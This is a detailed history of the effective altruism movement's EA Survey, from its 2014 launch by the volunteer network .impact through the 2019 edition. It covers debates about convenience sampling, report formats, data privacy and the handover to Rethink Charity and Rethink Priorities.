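# The history of the EA Survey, from .impact to Rethink Charity and Rethink Priorities

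## The volunteer group .impact and the people who began the survey

The EA Survey is a recurring questionnaire about people in the effective altruism movement, covering who they are, how they found it, what they give and which causes they favour. Volunteers launched the first edition in May 2014 through a loose network called .impact, together with a small charity, Charity Science. Rethink Charity later took over the survey, followed by Rethink Priorities.

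Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to start it, recalls that it began with charitable giving, then broadened to career choice and later to which global problems are most urgent. Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, traces the movement to at least four communities that converged between 2008 and 2012. One formed around LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality, and another around the charity evaluator GiveWell. A third met on Felicifia, a utilitarian web forum. The fourth was a pair of Oxford organisations, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

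Nobody kept a list of all effective altruists, which limits what a survey can do. Hurford, Reese and colleagues, in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (published in March 2015), compared their task with polling Americans. A pollster knows where Americans live and can send questions to a random selection of them. But nobody can tell who is an effective altruist without asking, and it makes no sense to ask random people all over the world. Statisticians call the missing list a sampling frame. In the forum discussion under the report, one defender of the survey wrote that the team would "definitely" have used a sampling frame had one existed.

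The organisers are left with a convenience sample, made up of the people they can reach who choose to answer. Some groups are easier to reach than others. Suppose a movement has 1,000 people, half of whom read a particular website, and that 60% of the readers answer a survey but only 20% of the rest do. The sample then holds 300 readers and 100 others, so readers look like three quarters of the movement. If the movement doubles and the response rates stay the same, readers still look like three quarters. Unlike a random sample, a lopsided one doesn't tend to get closer to the truth as it grows. The organisers also can't work out how lopsided their sample is, because they would need a full list of the movement's members, which they don't have.

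### A network for spare time

Peter Hurford and Ozzie Gooen started .impact in the summer of 2013, according to Hurford in a review of the group's work through 2015. They had noticed that a newcomer to the movement could give money or change career but had no useful way to volunteer a few spare hours. In its launch statement, .impact offered to connect volunteers with projects and to teach the volunteers something along the way. It promised open-source work, published meeting notes and as little central authority as possible, with votes on important decisions. Anyone could join the weekly online meetings. The Facebook group had 114 members at that point and was gaining about five a week.

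In the spring of 2014, four of the volunteers, including Hurford and Gooen, reviewed the group's work in *What has .impact done so far?* They counted 25 projects that had reached active development, seven of which had since gone dormant. The whole effort had taken less than $50 in cash and about 860 hours, worth $34,400 at $40 an hour. They conceded that "most of our impact lies in our yet-to-be-realized potential".

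One volunteer, Patrick Brinich-Langlois, had put about 250 hours into Skillshare, a site for offering free help and lessons. It had 55 users, and perhaps four to six people had reported using it successfully. Its public launch was four months late because nobody could face promoting it, not because of any technical problem. In the early months, many members spent more time in meetings than on projects. Despite several recruiting drives, the group had not added a single regular contributor, defined as someone who gave more than three hours a week, to the four it began with. Hurford and colleagues still estimated a roughly 70% chance that their hours had done at least as much good as a comparable donation to GiveWell, though they admitted that much of the evidence was anecdotal.

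One of the unfinished projects in that review is a "Yearly EA Decision Survey", intended to gather useful statistics on the movement. The authors reported steady progress on it but could not yet tell how valuable it would be.

Over the next two years .impact largely gave up its original way of working. It had started with project meetings, where people brought their own ideas and looked for support. Many of those ideas were never finished, and many of the finished ones had few users. The group then tried "workathons", long blocks of time in which people worked on projects instead of talking about them. It held twelve between July and October 2015. These went better, but people gradually stopped taking part, and the organisers struggled to find tasks that suited whoever turned up.

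Under the third model, the "focus project", the leadership picked the projects it thought most important and looked for people to fill defined roles in them, preferably as paid full-time or part-time staff. Hurford saw a "dramatic increase" in speed and reliability but gave no figures. The model also cost money, and in 2016 .impact raised funds for its own operations for the first time, with a budget of $67,000 from 25 donors. Volunteers could still run their own projects, and the group began to host a second paid team, Students for High-Impact Charity, which had separate management and funding.

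The survey was one of the main projects, but the largest was the Local Effective Altruism Network, which had helped to start more than 100 local groups. Hurford's review lists the survey third, after the network and a newsletter with over 7,000 subscribers. Hurford expected the survey to produce data that could be compared from year to year, but valued it just as much as a way to make contact with new people and track the movement's donations. The staff also used survey answers to evaluate the local groups. So from early on the survey was partly a research project and partly a means of recruitment, and recruitment favoured reaching as many people as possible over reaching a representative sample.

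### Two accounts of the founding

According to Hurford, the founders were Hurford and Gooen. But Tee Barnett, the executive director who announced the group's change of name on 30 May 2017, called Tom Ash and Hurford the "co-founders" in *.impact is now Rethink Charity*.

The review of spring 2014 is the earliest of these sources, and it supports Hurford. Its authors listed the four regular contributors at the beginning as Hurford, Gooen, Brinich-Langlois and Ciarán Phillips, and described Gooen and Hurford as the main project managers. Ash is on neither list. (They also counted from "mid-October" 2013, not from the summer. The likeliest explanation is a few months of planning before the launch.)

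Ash became prominent later. Ash wrote every regular update on EA projects from May 2015 to March 2016 that the EA Forum's entry *.impact* collects, and was handling the group's job applications by late 2015. In 2017 Ash and Hurford were the group's two most prominent board members, and Barnett's post does not mention Gooen. Barnett may have credited the two senior people who were still there. The evidence better supports Hurford and Gooen as the founders.

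### Hurford, Ash and Moss

Hurford now goes by Peter Wildeford, and the EA Forum lists the 2014 results under that name. Before the survey, Hurford volunteered for Animal Charity Evaluators and wrote frequently on LessWrong. Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* lists three posts from July and August 2013 in which Hurford explained a sceptical view of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hurford was also learning to program, and had spent 37.5 hours on a job board for .impact, partly as practice. The group concluded in a review that a simple table would have served users better. Hurford used these programming skills on the survey, as its main analyst and the writer of the open-source software that processed the answers.

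Ash and Hurford already knew each other's work. Anthis remembers both of them from Felicifia. In early 2013, Ash and Hurford planned a joint defence of global poverty as a cause. A comment on the shared draft reads, "Progress since then has been... slow."

Ash had a background in recruiting for the movement. The four posts under Ash's name at 80,000 Hours, from April 2013 to February 2014, all advertise jobs or internships, and Giving What We Can published two similar notices by Ash in the same period. *Career opportunities in effective altruism outreach*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, told applicants to write to Ash with questions about the process. For the first edition of the survey, Ash led the data collection and passed the answers to the analysts with the names removed. The team kept collection and analysis separate in case seeing the results early tempted Ash to skew them.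 Ash continued collecting until 5 October 2014, the day Ash first saw a draft of the analysis, and the analysts ignored everything that arrived afterwards.

Of the three, David Moss had the smallest part in 2014 but stayed involved with the survey the longest. According to the Rethink Priorities profile *David Moss*, Moss studied philosophy at Cambridge, does academic research in moral psychology, and worked for Charity Science before becoming principal research director at Rethink Priorities. Moss and Jacy Reese, who is called Anthis in the history quoted above, helped prepare the first edition's questionnaire and assisted Hurford with the analysis. A year later Moss and Ash signed the call for questions for the second edition, which they described as "a community project run through .impact".

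### Earlier surveys

Others had already tried to survey effective altruists, each through a single channel. In 2013, Joey Savoie and Xio Kikauka of Charity Science interviewed 42 people, many of them highly active in the movement. Savoie had co-founded the charity, which aimed to increase funding for high-impact charities, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The interviewees tended to have left-leaning parents and to have been altruistic before they discovered the movement. Those who spent more time on EA activities tended to give a larger share of their income (a correlation of 0.4).

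The people Savoie and Kikauka interviewed typically donated 10% of their income. The median in the later 2014 survey was about a third of that. Hurford and colleagues thought the figures differed because the interviewees came from Savoie and Kikauka's own networks and were probably unusually generous.

80,000 Hours surveyed the people who used its service, mostly to measure its effect on them. The careers they had in mind included academia (16%), finance and software engineering (9% each), and medicine and non-profit work (8% each). Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours used the same results to estimate that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world.

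The largest group turned up in LessWrong's regular census of its readers. The 2013 edition, whose results the blogger Scott Alexander posted on 19 January 2014, asked whether they identified as effective altruists. Hurford and colleagues put the number who did at 468 in one passage and 432 in another, and don't explain the difference. The median donation among these self-described effective altruists was $0. Gwern later reanalysed two years of the data in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* and found that people who identified with the movement did give more than others of the same age and income, but many of them were young and not earning much.

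All three were convenience samples too, and none could speak for people outside its own circle.

### The announcement of May 2014

Ash announced "the first annual survey of effective altruists" on 2 May 2014. Both the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey* index and Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* credit the post to Ash. Writing in the first person, Ash thanked Hurford, Moss, Anthis and Ben Landau-Taylor for their help. The post originally appeared on the Effective Altruism Blog, LessWrong and Facebook. The EA Forum's copy is dated four months before the forum opened that September.

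The questionnaire had around 40 questions, most of them multiple choice, on politics, religion, donations, causes and actions taken. Ash offered $250 of personal money to one participant. The anonymised results would be public and "not belong to any individual or organisation". The announcement did not name a host. The report on the results, published ten months later, credited a team from .impact and Charity Science. But the EA Forum's index now attributes the 2014 edition to Rethink Charity, a name .impact adopted in 2017.

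Ash also predicted few conservatives or libertarians, more than 70% men, and most of the money going to poverty charities. Readers on LessWrong soon pointed out that the survey's examples of other social movements were all left-wing and came just before a question about political views, which might influence the answers. Ash admitted the mistake and offered to add other examples. Another reader objected that the form grouped utilitarians with everyone else who judges actions by their consequences.

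In a comment on .impact's review of its first months, one reader asked whether any poll showed how many self-described effective altruists held various beliefs, and suggested that .impact run one. Someone soon replied, "We've just launched one, with Peter's help".

Ash wanted the survey to gather statistics and also to supply the first entries for a map of effective altruists, with contact details, and for a register of planned donations and pledges to any cause, which the organisers could check each year. People would opt in to the map and the register, and both were to appear "immediately afterwards". Ash also wanted an open platform on which others could run follow-up surveys. The register opened on 3 October 2014, along with a set of public member profiles, and Ash presented the map in January 2015, two months before the survey's results came out.

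## The 2014 and 2015 surveys: one long report each

In 2014, 2,408 people opened the survey. Hurford and colleagues' summary of the results says that all of them took it, but the software created a blank entry whenever someone opened the questionnaire and closed it again. Only 1,146 visitors (47.6%) answered the question that decided who counted: "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?" Of those, 813 said yes, and most of the published figures describe these valid respondents. The other 1,262 visitors didn't answer the question, and nobody knows who they were. They may have been outsiders who saw that the survey wasn't for them, or effective altruists who lost interest, in which case the results overrepresent the more enthusiastic ones.

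The identity question let in eleven people who called themselves effective altruists but also said they had never heard of effective altruism. Bernadette Young, who had commented on the team's drafts, suspected that the question had not worked as intended. She was also puzzled that nearly a fifth of the 813 had skipped simple questions such as gender and student status, and asked whether people who started the survey twice had been counted twice. Ash replied that the software saved each page of answers separately, and that a search for repeated names and email addresses had found a few duplicates, which had since been deleted.

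Young then noticed that only 30 to 50 people had skipped each of the earlier questions, but 150 to 220 had skipped each of those after income and donations. People had probably stopped to look up their finances and never come back. The demographic questions came at the end, so the finding that 75% of the sample were men is based on 664 people, not 813.

### The plan the analysts dropped

Separating Ash's data collection from the analysis could not prevent the analysts from picking whichever comparisons looked best, and the separation was incomplete because Hurford was credited with both. To limit their own choices, the analysts wrote a pre-registration in early September 2014, four months after the survey opened. A pre-registration is a public plan that commits researchers to an analysis in advance.

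The plan called for four regressions, which estimate how much each of several factors matters while holding the others constant. The factors were where people had first heard of effective altruism, which groups had got them more involved, how many friends they had in the movement, their moral philosophy, and where they had found the survey. The outcomes were the share of income that non-students gave away, career path, favoured causes and diet.

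The team abandoned all four regressions because two of the questions let people tick several boxes. A respondent could say that both LessWrong and GiveWell had drawn them in, and could support work on poverty, animals and AI safety at once, so there was no single value to put into the equation. The usual workaround is to give every group and every cause its own yes-or-no variable, but that would have turned four regressions into a dozen or more. The team published percentages and averages instead, and tested whether people who had reached the survey through different links gave different answers.

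The regressions had been a way around the sampling problem, because an analyst can compare LessWrong readers with people from animal charities even if too many LessWrong readers answer the survey. But that imbalance can distort a percentage for the whole movement, and the report now consisted mostly of such percentages.

### Lewis's objection

Hurford and colleagues posted the results on 17 March 2015, and Gregory Lewis wrote in a reply the same day that the survey was mainly useful as "a cautionary example". Lewis had read drafts, and the team acknowledged in the report that he and Young disagreed with how it had looked for respondents.

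Lewis gave the example of a survey of Oxford's Christians that relies on churches to spread the word. The Catholic priest promises to announce it after the sermon, the Anglican secretary will put it in the next newsletter, and the evangelical pastor declines. The survey would find that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic and tend to oppose contraception.

Something similar had happened in 2014. LessWrong put the survey on its main page. The blog Slate Star Codex shared it, and so did mailing lists for two organisations close to LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality (the latter's list was for alumni). Giving What We Can did not email it to members. The team also failed to get GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism to share it, and blamed this partly on its own poor planning.

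Lewis thought this sample was skewed in a particularly bad way, because LessWrong readers were likely to differ from Giving What We Can members in gender, how much they gave and which causes they supported, which were the things the survey measured. The skew probably most affected the finding that more people had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong than anywhere else (255 of the 813).

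Nobody could correct for the bias either, because its size was unknown. Lewis would not have been surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong readers by 5–10%, or by a factor of three. With that much uncertainty, readers can learn very little even from a striking result. For example, a reader might believe that half of effective altruists are men and expect the survey to overstate that share by 15 points. If the survey reports 90%, the reader will mostly conclude that the sample was more skewed than expected, and will barely revise the original estimate.

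Lewis doubted that such data was better than nothing and was fairly confident that it had not been worth the couple of hundred hours people spent filling in the form. Someone with relevant expertise had raised the sampling problem within a few hours of the launch, and Lewis thought an immediate pause might have saved the project. Lewis credited the team for tracking where respondents came from and for showing drafts to its critics.

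The best reply came from a reader who argued that, however lopsided the sample, the survey still gave a minimum for the number of effective altruists and the amount they had donated, since anyone it missed could only add to the totals. Lewis accepted this but found few of the minimums surprising. The argument works better for the number of people than for the donations, because the $5.23 million reported for 2013 depends on honest reporting, and about $2 million of it came from a single donor.

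Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to the significance test the team had used to show that poverty was the "clear leader" among four main causes. The test only ruled out exactly equal support, which nobody had expected, and the most popular cause had less than twice the support of the least popular. Reese agreed that the test was misleading. Hurford replied that other people had asked for more such tests.

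Chris Smith, who designed consumer surveys for a living, recommended commercial software and offered to pay for it, at about £300. The software could have queried invalid ages such as "John" and seven, which two respondents had entered. Smith also advised testing drafts on at least twenty people who had not helped to write them.

### Checks on the sample

The team had run its own checks, mainly by looking at which links people used to reach the survey. Of the 813, 288 came from LessWrong, 165 from the main EA Facebook group and 121 from personal messages. The software could not trace another 228. The links were also only a rough guide to where people had found the survey, since fewer than half of those who used the LessWrong link said they had found it on LessWrong.

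| | LessWrong | EA Facebook group | Personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 84.5% | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 21.2% | 35.2% | 28.9% |
| Students | 33.0% | 53.4% | 45.2% |
| Support work on poverty | 65.6% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| Support work on existential risk | 45.5% | 40.0% | 33.9% |

Hurford and colleagues wrote that the groups differed in gender and diet but not significantly in donations or choice of cause, so it mattered less than they had feared if one group was too large. This contradicts their table, which marks the difference on existential risk as highly significant, and an earlier passage where they call that difference "no surprise". The percentages for the three main groups alone give a p-value of roughly 0.09, just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the discrepancy may come from the people who arrived by other routes. Either way, a gap of almost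 12 points is hard to dismiss, and a non-significant result is not evidence that two groups are alike.

If the three groups in the table made up the whole movement, and each group's respondents were typical of that group, the share of men in the movement would be between 70% and 85%, whatever the groups' relative sizes. Both conditions are doubtful. The comparison doesn't show whether the survey reached the three groups in the right proportions, and it includes no data on groups the survey missed.

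Giving What We Can looks like one of those. It had 644 members in November 2014, but the team found only 72 respondents who had given 10% of their income or more. The two numbers shouldn't match exactly, since some members were students on a 1% pledge and others had broken their pledges, but the gap is still large.

In a second check, the team tested whether the survey had reached a fair cross-section of the Facebook group. They picked 200 members at random from the group's list of about 4,200 names, some of them spam accounts, and messaged each of them, offering a chance at a $250 prize. Only 28 (14%) replied. They did not differ significantly from the 165 people who had come through the group's link, but with 28 people, a percentage near one half has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Students made up 53% of one sample and 35% of the other, and even that difference was not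 statistically significant. The team admitted that the check was "hardly an actual validation". Because members could ignore the message, those who replied were also not a truly random sample of the group.

Comparisons with older surveys gave mixed results. 80,000 Hours had found the same five main routes into the movement in almost the same order, which makes LessWrong's prominence less likely to be a fluke, although that survey was a convenience sample too. The results matched LessWrong's 2013 census poorly. Among non-students, the median donation was $1,000 for people who came through the LessWrong link and $50 for the effective altruists in the census. The team wrote that it "did not do a good job" of capturing this group, but concluded a few pages later that the survey compared well with earlier ones.

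Some readers thought the Facebook group might be a useful benchmark for the whole movement. Moss doubted that it was representative. Lewis thought it was less likely than LessWrong to distort the balance of causes, though its members were probably younger and better with computers. But nobody could get a clean Facebook sample from the existing data, because many people belonged to both the Facebook group and LessWrong, and those who had already clicked on LessWrong's link would be missing from the Facebook figures.

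### The second edition

In 2015 the team dealt with that overlap by changing the order of release. In November they posted the survey in the EA Facebook group first, with strict instructions not to share it. Lewis was among those who had suggested collecting a separate sample this way. The survey then went to the EA Forum, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. LessWrong again promoted it prominently, but this time Giving What We Can agreed to put it in its newsletter. Ash moved the closing date from the end of December to the end of January so that student groups could circulate the survey after the holidays.

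The early answers all came from members of the Facebook group, so the team could use them as a benchmark for comparison with later responses. As in 2014, the groups differed in gender and diet but not significantly in donations or main cause. The staggered release made the comparison cleaner, but the benchmark was still a convenience sample of one online group. The team could show that LessWrong's readers differed from Facebook's early responders, but not which group was more representative of the movement.

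Cundy (2016) published the results on 29 July in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*. Chris Cundy was new to the survey's reports, while Hurford continued to supply software. Of the 2,904 respondents, 2,352 identified as effective altruists and were counted as valid. That was nearly three times the previous year's 813, but the survey was also distributed differently, so the increase is a poor measure of the movement's growth. The share of people who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 31% to 20%, but this is hard to interpret for the same reason. Newcomers may have been arriving by other routes, or the survey may have reached more people outside LessWrong.

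Cundy also reported that 37% of those who answered had sometimes held back from the movement because they felt they were not "EA enough", and that 64% found it welcoming. One reader pointed out that people who felt unwelcome were less likely to fill in the survey. This was Lewis's problem again, since whether people responded depended partly on the trait being measured.

The low median donation, $330, drew the most comment. The survey asked about donations in 2014, but 37% of respondents had joined in 2015 and another 24% during 2014, so for most respondents the figure covered a period before or just after they joined. When a reader raised this, the team recalculated the median for the 467 people involved since 2013 or earlier and got $1,500. Even that may overstate the movement's typical giving, since it leaves out people who had lost interest and left.

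Another reader, Vipul Naik, complained that the figures were 19 months old when they appeared. Naik proposed running the survey in January, just after the donation year ended, and publishing before the next winter's giving season. The team agreed that the start of the year would be better but was unsure about waiting another six months to begin.

Moss and Ash explained in *Suggestions thread for questions for the 2015 EA Survey* that the team had left out a question on race in 2014 because nobody could think of a benefit large enough to justify asking something so sensitive. They were also considering dropping the questions on gender, diet and religion, on which they already had recent data. Readers protested that the movement was trying to become more diverse and needed to know whether it was succeeding. Some suggested moving the personal questions to the end, where the first edition had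 lost a fifth of its answers.

The team kept the questions about gender and diet but still did not ask about race. After the results came out, Garrett Broad criticised the omission in a talk at a symposium on animal advocacy, and a reader passed the criticism on and asked the team to include the question next time.

### One PDF and a public repository

Both editions appeared as a single long PDF (30 pages for 2014 and about 25 for 2015) with a summary on the EA Forum, so nothing was published until the whole document was ready. The first took ten months from the launch in May 2014. Hurford attributed this to hard work and the "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take. The second took about eight months. A team member said the work had passed through quite a few hands and hoped to have one full-time person on it the following year. Despite the long wait, the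 report showed signs of haste, as its table of contents listed a section on local groups that was missing from the document.

The team also released the anonymised answers and its code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so anyone could rerun the analysis. *The 2014 EA Survey*, .impact's guide to the first repository, describes a script that combined the main survey with a separate version Animal Charity Evaluators had run for its own audience, then cleaned and analysed the combined data.

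Readers began using the data almost at once. One noticed that the report's third most popular cause, "rationality", had appeared on the questionnaire as "Improving rationality or science", and Hurford admitted the mistake. Five days after publication, another reader posted *Effective altruism survey results*, an interactive tool for charting the answers. This reader had converted the currencies independently and got the same median donation as the team, $450, and a mean of $9,054 against the team's $8,906. The reader also found that some columns were mixed up in the first 17 rows of the main file.

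The 2014 survey collected answers on political views, but the report left them out, and Ash posted the totals only when a reader asked. The 2015 report also left out political views, according to *EA Survey 2017 Series*.

The PDFs were harder to keep online. In February 2020 a reader of the post by Hurford and colleagues found that the link to the 2014 report was dead. Hurford fixed it the same day but had to replace it again in June 2022. The site that hosted the 2015 report also stopped working. The team moved the file to Rethink Priorities' website, but a reader found that link broken too. The forum posts contained only the summaries, so readers lost access to the full tables and the appendix on sampling whenever a link failed.

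## The 2017, 2018 and 2019 surveys under Rethink Charity

There was no 2016 survey. When the next one opened on 19 April 2017, the team apologised for the missing year and explained that, as an all-volunteer group, it had struggled to organise a survey. The 2015 results had come out only in July 2016, less than nine months before the 2017 survey opened.

On 30 May, six weeks into the 2017 survey, Barnett announced that .impact, which hosted the survey, and Students for High-Impact Charity were joining to form Rethink Charity. Most of the money and staff time would go to three programmes: the network of local groups, the classes and clubs for high-school students, and online campaigns in which supporters raise money from people they know. Barnett listed the survey among the other projects, as "an important annual initiative". He named full-time managers for the local groups and the school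 programme, but nobody for the survey.

The three priorities didn't last long. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 09/2017* (2017) reported that by September the organisation was "throttling down" on online fundraisers and on the independent volunteer projects that still used the .impact name. The future of the local groups network depended on an assessment. Rethink Charity put most of its effort into the school programme and helping donors give tax-efficiently to charities abroad. The survey, which had no paid team to reassign, continued.

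### The 2017 edition

Ellen McGeoch, Hurford and Ash led the 2017 survey. McGeoch collected the answers and removed the names, then Hurford and Michael Sadowsky analysed them (McGeoch and Hurford 2017). This division of labour was much like that of 2014. The analysts froze the data on 16 June, the day the survey closed, and left out anything that arrived later.

The team approached more than 300 people and groups who could share the survey or let someone post it, and gave each a link with its own tracking tag. Emails to everyone who had left an address in an earlier edition produced three completed surveys, perhaps because mail programs filed them under promotions. The movement's newsletter devoted a whole issue to the survey, and the team was surprised by how few people came from it. 80,000 Hours mentioned the survey briefly at the end of one newsletter. Someone writing for 80,000 Hours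 later estimated that promoting it more heavily could have more than doubled the number of responses, and would have raised the share from people who had found the movement through 80,000 Hours.

The LessWrong link, which had brought in over a third of the first edition's valid respondents, now accounted for 19 of 856, or 2.2%. The 2014 sampling dispute had mainly been about that link, but its smaller share didn't show that the new mix of respondents was any better. One reader thought the blog Slate Star Codex was now overrepresented, and the team suspected so too but had no figures to correct for it. McGeoch and Hurford also reported that people who arrived through different channels differed in their favoured causes and demographics, but not in income or donations. In the first two editions, the team had reported no significant difference in causes.

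Two outside comparisons went better. Slate Star Codex had surveyed 5,500 of its readers two months earlier, and the effective altruists among them resembled the blog's readers in the EA Survey on many demographic questions. This only suggests that the EA Survey had reached the kind of Slate Star Codex reader who fills in surveys. The other comparison used the EA Facebook group, where new members have to say how they heard of effective altruism. The team compared 100 of these answers, which the group's moderators had collected in late 2017, with those of 406 survey respondents who belonged to the group and had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017. In the eighth article of the *EA Survey 2017 Series*, the team judged the match to be close. Because the question was mandatory, the moderators' data avoided the problem of people choosing whether to respond, but the sample was small and came from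 one channel.

The 2017 results cover 1,837 people, down from 2,352 valid respondents in 2015, and a reader asked whether the movement was shrinking. The team didn't know, but suggested that people might be tired of surveys. Nearly 20% more of the respondents had joined in 2016 than in 2015, which suggests that the movement was not shrinking. Like the rise in 2015, the change in the number of responses is weak evidence about the size of the movement.

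The team had tried to reduce survey fatigue by offering previous participants a "Donations Only" version. It covered donations and a few other questions, and the team could link the answers to a person's earlier ones by matching email addresses. The short version left a large gap in the demographic results. The 2017 survey was the first to report on race, after the complaints about its omission in 2015, and readers of the *EA Survey 2017 Series* wondered why 621 people seemed to have declined to answer. The team replied that 554 people had never seen the question because they had taken the short version.

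That was a non-random 30% of the sample. A critic pointed out that people eligible for the short form had probably been in the movement longer, so their absence could distort comparisons with earlier years, and that the article hadn't mentioned this. The gender question probably had the same gap, since it had almost the same number of answers as the race question (1,080 against 1,069).

### From one report to a series

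The team also stopped publishing one long PDF, because it thought the previous report, at around 30 pages, had been unwieldy and had put readers off. The first of eight topical posts appeared on the EA Forum on 29 August 2017, and McGeoch and Hurford promised a "more digestible and engaging format". Readers could now see some results before every chapter was finished, and each post had its own comment section.

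One reader would have preferred a single post, which would be easier to find later, and wanted at least all the demographic results in one place. The first demographics post had left out race and politics, which the team covered in a second post on 18 September, "by popular demand".

The team promised to compile the posts into a single report once the series was complete, for readers who wanted everything together. The promise still appeared in the eighth article, but the combined report appears never to have come out. In April 2018, under the launch post by Tee Barnett (2018), *Please Take the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey!*, a reader said they had expected the 2017 series to finish before the next survey began. A team member agreed that this was a fair assumption, but said that publication "kinda fell apart with the December holidays", again because everyone was a volunteer. The team planned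 to organise the next series better.

### The 2018 edition

Lauren Whetstone led the 2018 survey, which ran from 23 April to 25 May. It is not clear whether anyone paid her. In March, Rethink Charity wrote in its *Donor Briefing 03/2018* (2018) that it was "hiring for the 2018 EA survey", but it also asked for volunteers to join the team. The LessWrong announcement, *Please Take the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey* (2018), came from "the EA Survey volunteer team". Most of this suggests that the work was unpaid, though "hiring" could mean that a paid leader managed volunteers.

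Whetstone and Hurford (2018) explained in *EA Survey 2018 Series* that the team moved from LimeSurvey, its open-source software, to the commercial service SurveyMonkey because SurveyMonkey looked better and took less time to format. The team also dropped the Donations Only version because its convenience didn't make up for the missing answers. Whetstone and Hurford added that collecting donation data hadn't been the main reason for running the survey "for a long time".

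The other new feature was a separate, fully anonymous "Community Survey" on the health of the community, including sexual harassment and assault. Within two hours of the launch post, a reader with some knowledge of the research objected to its wording. People disagree about what counts as harassment or assault, and many who have experienced it don't use those words, so researchers ask about specific acts instead. The reader also wanted a warning before the questions. Others hadn't noticed the second survey, and one had to go through the main survey again, declaring the answers inaccurate, to find it. The team had never run anything like it and asked for suggestions. Five days after the main survey opened, about 10% of those taking it were also taking the anonymous one, which the team considered "not unreasonable". The answers could not have given a reliable rate of harassment in the movement,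 because so few people took part and they could decide whether to do so after learning the subject.

The main survey was taken by 3,537 people, of whom 2,607 were valid respondents. Both figures were records, but the organisers made the increase look larger than it was. Whetstone and Hurford compared 3,537 with 1,837 for 2017, which suggests that participation nearly doubled. The 2017 figure almost certainly excludes people who didn't identify with effective altruism, since the team had left them out of its analysis and the subgroups in one of the 2017 articles add up to exactly 1,837. Comparing valid respondents in each year gives an increase of 42%. Similarly, Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) put the new total roughly 1,000 above the 2015 record, but counting all participants in each year gives a difference of 633.

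Much of the growth came through the newsletter, which had disappointed the team in 2017 but now brought in 1,228 people, more than a third of the total. Emails to past respondents produced 192 responses, up from three. A Facebook group called Optimal Memes brought in 193 people, more than the main EA Facebook group, while LessWrong's link brought in only 22.

Because the mix of channels had changed this much, a new check on the sample would have been useful. Whetstone and Hurford instead referred readers to previous years' work and repeated a passage from the 2017 post, including its figure of 19 LessWrong referrals out of 856. Of the 930 people missing from the valid sample, they accounted for only the 315 who hadn't indicated that they were effective altruists. A reader asked about the rest, and the team addressed this in a later post.

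Results began to appear in September. Readers quickly noticed that the gender percentages in the first version of the demographics post added up to 107%, and the team corrected them.

### The withdrawn dataset

As in earlier years, the team posted the individual answers on GitHub with the names removed. The links later stopped working, and readers who asked why learned that the data was "temporarily offline".

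Whetstone and Hurford later explained that they had decided to reissue the file in a more private form after "careful consideration" and feedback from the community. They mentioned no case of anyone being identified, but admitted that the survey's terms for sharing people's details had been ambiguous.

Removing names isn't enough to make such a file anonymous. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* (2018), six respondents lived in Bristol and seven in Baltimore. Someone who knew a respondent's city, year of birth and diet could probably find that person's row and see their income, donations and politics. The new version therefore left out cities, birth years and all free-text answers, gave ages as ranges, and censored the country column.

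Respondents had chosen whether to share their details with the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and a public register of donations. The team also entirely removed anyone who had refused all three and hadn't agreed to any other sharing. This was a cautious reading of an unclear consent form, but outsiders could no longer reproduce the published figures exactly, because the analysts had used a larger sample. A new form let people withdraw their answers from any edition of the survey, and the team promised a clearer opt-out question for the following year.

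### Rethink Priorities and the analysis

Hurford and Marcus A. Davis had meanwhile founded a research group, Rethink Priorities, inside Rethink Charity. It began in January 2018, and *Announcing Rethink Priorities* (Hurford and Davis, 2018) introduced it to the movement on 2 March. Davis worked on it full-time and Hurford part-time. They intended to study neglected causes, starting with vaccines and corporate campaigns for animal welfare, and gave themselves a year to show some effect or close down. They also wanted to publish short pieces often, as "minimal publishing units", an approach the survey team had adopted the previous summer.

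The plan did not include the survey. In reply to a question about funding, a member of Rethink Charity's leadership listed the survey and Rethink Priorities as separate projects. But Hurford was the survey's main analyst, and Rethink Priorities soon hired Moss from within Rethink Charity as well, so the people who knew how to analyse the results worked at Rethink Priorities by the time they were ready.

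The credit lines under the 2017 posts described the survey as "a volunteer-led project of Rethink Charity". The 2018 credit lines omitted "volunteer-led" and described it as a project of Rethink Charity "with analysis and commentary from researchers at Rethink Priorities". A post in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* on how people join the movement lists Moss, Hurford and Neil Dullaghan as the analysts.

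Hurford and Davis (2018) went further that December in *Rethink Priorities Plans for 2019*, writing, "We ran the EA Survey". This was generous to Rethink Priorities, since Whetstone, who had led the 2018 team and collected the data, is not among the ten staff members they named, and Dullaghan was a recent hire. But the two organisations overlapped a lot, which makes the claim easier to understand. Hurford had co-founded both, and Moss was a senior analyst at Rethink Priorities and also director of research for all of Rethink Charity.

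Rethink Priorities was still formally a project of Rethink Charity, but it had its own budget, about $447,000 for 2019, and raised its own money. Rethink Charity provided legal and administrative support with little managerial oversight, and in *Donor Briefing 02/2019* (2019) it compared its role to an incubator's. It expected its projects to become stand-alone brands. The briefings still listed the survey under Rethink Charity's own heading.

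### The 2019 edition

Moss ran the 2019 survey, which closed on 15 October. The EA Meta Fund, which made grants to organisations that support the movement, awarded the survey $20,000 in August. According to the fund's *July 2019* (2019), Rethink Charity would receive $15,000 to design and run the survey, and the Centre for Effective Altruism would receive $5,000 to buy extra analysis from Rethink. The fund's managers found the survey's value difficult to quantify, but knew that some organisations regularly worked with its analysts when planning their strategy. They gave Rethink Priorities a separate grant of $12,000 in the same round.

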